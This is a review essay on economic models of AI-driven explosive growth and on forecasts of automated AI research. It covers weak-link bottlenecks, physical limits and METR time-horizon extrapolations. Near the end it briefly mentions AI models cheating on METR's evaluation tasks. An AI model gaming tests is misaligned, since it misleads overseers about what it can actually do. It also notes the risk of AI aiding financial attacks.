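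Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even if each replaced four workers, 10 million humanoids would replace only about 1% of the world's workforce. But the scenario doesn't include robots speeding up their own production, since people still run everything. That would start only after the early robots were at work.

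### Why hard tasks can hold growth down

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of automation, with machines taking over a rising share of the tasks used to produce goods and ideas. In their model, growth can speed up, and under some conditions output reaches infinity in a finite time (a singularity). But growth can also stay modest when nearly everything is automated because, they write, it depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

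Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work. Of these, 90 go to tasks that become 10% more efficient every year, and 10 go to tasks that improve by only 1%.

| Year | Hours on fast-improving tasks | Hours on slow-improving tasks | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 9.0% |
| 25 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 5.4% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 1.9% |

The machines improve as fast in year 50 as at the start, yet growth has fallen by almost four-fifths. The hard tasks now take up nearly 90% of the remaining time, so further progress on the easy ones adds little to growth. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. Growth stays high only if hard tasks keep joining the group that improves quickly, which may be why centuries of automation have produced fairly steady growth instead of an explosion. The limit disappears if the last hard task joins that group too.

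### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when the world's output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They give three arguments that AI could cause such growth.

If AI and robots did the labour, the economy would have increasing returns, meaning that 1% more of every input would raise output by more than 1%. Research on the American economy suggests that 1% more research effort raises technology by about 0.32% in the long run (an r of 0.32), which is too little for research alone to sustain an acceleration. But companies could also expand a workforce of AI and robots by investing. If 1% more machines and robots raised output by 1%, the total return would be 1.32%, so growth would accelerate. It would accelerate even if they raised output by only 0.7%, because the total return would still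 be above 1%.

Another argument needs no new technology at all, because the number of AI workers could grow fast enough by itself. Let s be the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs no more than:

s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the hardware cost at about $15,000, based on a guess at how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is normal for a Western country. If the hardware cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of up to about 10,000, so the result is much less certain than the formula makes it look. Cheaper hardware would lower the required savings rate.

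The remaining argument is that output could jump if AI automated many tasks within a few years, even if growth later returned to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections to the case for explosive growth, including the possibilities that governments restrict AI, land and energy run short, people prefer goods and services from other people, and automation is slow. They find none of these decisive, often because the objection includes no estimate of how much growth would still be possible. They consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not, but warn against much confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

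The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this case relies on the AK model, in which doubling capital always doubles output. The objection also has some force against Binder, because the input-output tables assume the same proportionality. It is weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu, whose first argument still holds if returns to capital diminish moderately.

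Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. A company could therefore have a self-sustaining research loop for some time before the wider economy grew much faster.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slow growth. It calls essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits the output of the whole chain. Jones and Tonetti conclude from historical data that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on a given task. If automation had stopped in 1950, American business productivity would have grown 87% less after that, even if the machines already in use had improved just as much.

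They then calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. With c as the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ for how easily one task can replace another, GDP rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of GDP | 1% | 2% | 6% |
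| Half of all human work, a third of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, even making the output of half of all human work unlimited and free would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people. If one does, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that task, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

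Jones and Tonetti based the historical part of the model on ChatGPT's estimates of the share of tasks businesses had automated in different years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The model's estimate of how much AI raises output in 2060, compared with steady growth, also fell from 19% in a January draft to 13% in the March version.

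In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In the journal version, he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He also thinks the dangers could arrive before the benefits. An AI that excels only at software can't transform the economy, but it could help someone attack the financial system.

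### Replies to the weak-links argument

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once no weak links remain, and Binder assumes from the start that none do. They disagree mainly about how soon AI and robots will be able to do everything, which growth theory can't answer. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because automation may come earlier than they assume.

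The calculation for half of all human work also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they move to the jobs that AI can't do and are as good at them as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs doubles, and with the same σ of 0.3 the gain rises from 19% to about 48%. Binder goes further, arguing that if people had to do only one task in 20, everyone could work on that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good reply when the remaining work is fairly easy to learn, but not if the last tasks need rare skills, because former accountants, for example, can't quickly become surgeons.

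The two sides also measure different things. GDP counts goods at their prices, so when factories bring those prices close to zero, even an enormous increase in the number of goods adds little to GDP. Binder counts physical output for this reason. Factories could double their production every year while housing, care and other human services kept GDP growth slow. Physical output would be the more relevant measure for military power or the number of robots.

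*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts the weak-links papers with the network model of research fields, in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. A task that stays hard to automate for fifty years affects growth very differently from one that stays hard for five.

### Physical limits

Construction time mainly slows the start. Denain and Rivière expect a new robot factory to take 6 to 9 months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Delays also slow later growth, because an economy that doubles every ten months loses more than one doubling during a two-year project, but they don't limit how large the economy can eventually become.

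A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder doubts this because chip factories are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admits to not having studied the question in detail. However, an input with a small share of total cost can still hold up everything else, as with ASML's lithography machines.

Permits and other regulations also cause delays at the start, and could in principle stop growth. Binder thinks a lasting stop would be very hard to achieve, because factories would move to places that allowed them and those places would become much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu think it would require governments around the world to keep cooperating. They may all underestimate what regulation could do in the early years, when every automated factory would still depend on chips from a handful of companies.

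Energy slows the start because power plants require so much equipment, and later the choice of fuel matters. According to Binder, building an economy four times as large would largely use up the world's oil. Coal could support much more growth, but burning it would do catastrophic damage to the climate. At present costs, an economy that ran on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

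Raw materials have little effect at first, since mining makes up only about 1% of output. Copper is the hardest case among the major metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would mean mining about as much again as in all of history. Mines would have to use poorer ore, which takes more machinery. For an economy ten times as large, the ore's copper content would fall towards about 0.1%, below which extracting the metal could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Copper could therefore cap the level of production if nothing replaced it, but aluminium is plentiful and can replace it in most electrical equipment.

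Land sets a firmer cap, mostly through energy. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. Solar farms typically average roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, so supplying ten times present energy use would take 20 million square kilometres, or 13% of the world's land. Nuclear plants need much less space, but all the energy they produce ends up as heat. At about 60 times present energy use, that heat alone would warm the Earth roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. Reaching that level takes about six doublings, so an economy that doubled every year or two, and used energy in proportion, would get there in 6 to 12 years.

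## Forecasts of fully automated AI research

Self-building factories need AI that can design and run them, and the scenario assumes AI will take over AI research first. Forecasters' dates for this range from 2027 to mid-century, partly because they are predicting different things.

### Coder, researcher, successor and general AI

The least demanding milestone is an automated coder, which could still leave people to choose the experiments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define such a coder in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

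An automated researcher has to decide what to study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a "superhuman AI researcher". A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, though it might still do best with both.

Clark forecasts a frontier model that can train its own successor without human involvement. Such a model would only need to complete the training, even if the best human team could do it better. Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Chan and colleagues give a date for AI that completes research projects of several months, which is a smaller step because people could still choose the projects.

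Some forecasts are about general AI, which can do more than research. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows a chart in which the AI Futures Project's forecasters give dates from September 2027 to September 2028 for AI that beats top experts. All of them consider an automated researcher likely in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they may be overreacting and puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

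| Milestone | Forecaster | Date or probability | Published | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, in the April update | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 | Recent trends continue |
| Research projects of several months | Chan and colleagues | By mid-2028 | September 2026 | The trend since 2024 continues |
| Automated researcher | OpenAI, according to Toner and colleagues | By March 2028 | Reported January 2026 | A company goal, not a forecast |
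| Automated researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Automated researcher | Mowshowitz | Under 50% for 2027 | Late 2026 | No slowdown |
| Successor trained without people | Clark | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | None stated |
| Better than top experts at nearly everything | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
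| General AI | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Survey in April and May 2026 | It arrives before 2100 |

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The most common method starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If this length keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

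Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A horizon of three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, is 42 times as long and would take 5.4 doublings to reach. Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their April update, down from 5.5.

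| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Three months (500 hours) | 5.4 | June 2027 | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | December 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

If the length of the projects AI can complete doubles every seven months instead of every four, AI will reach three-month projects 16 months later and year-long projects 22 months later. Chan and colleagues use the three-month trend but give a date of mid-2028, about a year later than the trend implies.

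A model that fails half the time is also a poor replacement for a researcher. If the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, reaching the same length at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings. That adds nine months if task length doubles every four months, and 16 months if it doubles every seven.

The hardest part of these forecasts is choosing how long a task AI must be able to complete. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

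Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much faster AI makes software engineers. Engineers without AI have a speed-up of one, so the group treats anything above one as AI's contribution and assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals. For example, if AI now makes engineers twice as fast and its contribution doubles every six months, it will make them 17 times as fast in two years. This method also needs a target, and it relies on productivity estimates that often come from the engineers themselves.

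### Extrapolating the acceleration

The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies mostly on METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also use METR's estimates to derive a factor of about 1.7 for AI's own contribution.

They compare this with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. Early in the scenario, AI lets OpenBrain make a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. But better algorithms are only one source of better AI models. When the group reproduced the scenario in its current model, overall progress reached 1.7 times the historical pace in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). That would put Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario.

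Lifland and colleagues then estimate the date of an automated researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
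| Simulate research, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. The group treats it as the main ability that AI still lacks.

The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could be too cautious. But they are not independent, because they draw on much of the same information about Anthropic, from the company or from METR's visit there, and most of them project a recent rise forward for about as long as it has lasted. They also assume that AI caused most of the acceleration, as METR guesses. If AI contributed much less, there is less reason to expect more automation to bring another large speed-up.

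### Simulating research

A simulation can include factors that a straight-line extrapolation omits, such as limited computing power and the effect of automation on later research. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times, varying the quantities that are poorly known. For the November forecast, the group kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026.

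If 40 of 1,000 runs pass this test, the forecast is the median date in those 40. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but the result depends on why those runs were fast. In the typical run the group kept, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The shadow evaluations found nothing like this, although they tested older models on only two questions. If Anthropic's progress sped up because Claude does a huge amount of competent engineering, the runs match that speed for a different reason, and February 2027 is too early.

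The forecast moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. That figure implies fast growth from May to November, but the runs that match only the November figure typically grow even faster.

### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that general AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

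The panel's demanding definition explains only a little of the gap between its forecasts and others. AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks would meet that definition, and Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel also answered half a year before METR's study, which alone might have made some of its dates a few years earlier. After allowing for both factors, the forecasts still differ by about two decades.

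A single date also combines two questions: when AI will match researchers, and how much will change when it does. Two people can agree on the first and give very different answers to the second. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that separated the two questions. METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to give the probability that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast.

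### Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

Most participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people in important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they understood differently how automation works.

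In one forecast, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times more productive as it takes over more tasks. Hard tasks delay this only briefly, because faster research soon solves them too. In another forecast, AI also takes over more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early. The share of automated work rises in both forecasts, so a rising share isn't enough to tell which is correct.

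Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Similarly, a bottleneck that nobody has encountered may not exist, or research may not have reached it yet.

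METR's study narrows the disagreement a little. Its results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just another programming tool. But they are as consistent with a plateau that begins next year as with an explosion, because a doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop of AI improving AI will sustain itself.

Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that would be more informative, though companies publish little of it. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, people will probably remain necessary. If a company gives AI-designed experiments a growing share of its computing power, its managers have begun to trust AI's research taste. Hiring scientists while laying off junior engineers would suggest that a company expects to automate engineering but not the choice of research.

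The workshop participants also disagreed about what happens after AI research is automated. Some thought that AI good enough to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, and time for experiments that must be done one after another. If the second group is right, general AI could arrive years after the automated researcher.

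### Judgement, reliability and physical limits

Clark's forecast is among the faster ones, but he gives only a 30% chance for 2027 because he thinks AI can't yet come up with radically new ideas. He notes that no AI has had a comparable insight in the ten years since AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised experts with its "move 37". But he also argues that AI research rarely needs such insights. Most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is already good at much of that work. If no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that present methods have a fundamental flaw that people must fix.

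Clark is probably right about the usual work of AI companies. His argument is weaker for the automated researcher, which has to match the judgement of the best human teams. Agents that stop exploring after five hours, or answer criticism by adding caveats, are far from matching that judgement.

The argument about reliability rests on better data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures on real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles far shorter tasks there than in METR's tests, because real work is messier. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

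In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Their time horizon on real work was therefore roughly two hours, compared with the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 had reached in METR's tests in February. If the two-hour horizon doubles every four months, AI would complete three-month projects in mid-2029 instead of November 2027. If it doubles every seven months, AI would complete them in mid-2031.

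Naam's claim about growth is less certain. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). The length of task they could complete at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months, though changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Naam's 80% standard is stricter, and it may matter more for work that nobody checks.

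The physical limits (computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train a model) are a stronger objection to the earliest dates than to later ones. A forecast made in November for the following February leaves time for about one large training run, and Anthropic has since delayed its next one until at least January. Training time matters much less for a date in 2028.

### How earlier forecasts did

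Several forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August, even the AI Futures Project's fastest forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

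These forecasts look inaccurate only if METR's central estimate is right. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI itself would contribute a factor of only about 1.2, which is well within Greenblatt's range.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. Its team graded the scenario after the first few months, and Second Thoughts reports that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, but AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the prediction. The overall grade was higher mainly because it included benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it. Within a year, the scenario had gone from far too fast on AI's contribution to research to about five months too slow, if METR is right.

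By then, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) had put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because it projected smaller speed-ups before that point. The November 2026 data suggest that this revision was too large. Eli Lifland's median forecast for an automated researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of a single report.

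The *AI 2027* team had never agreed that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027, despite the "after all" in the headline of the November forecast, which gives that year. In a note added to *AI 2027*, the team explains that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

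Older forecasts also underestimated progress in software. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two well-known forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson. Both were close on company spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra's number came mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task.

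OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and, by its own assessment, had one that month. Its goal for March 2028 is much more ambitious, so the intern is only modest evidence that OpenAI will reach that goal on time.

Some forecasts may never be clearly proved right or wrong. According to Clark, Cotra thought in early 2026 that it was reasonable to expect AI to complete tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall above or below 100 hours depending on how METR counts cheating, so they can't show whether she was right.
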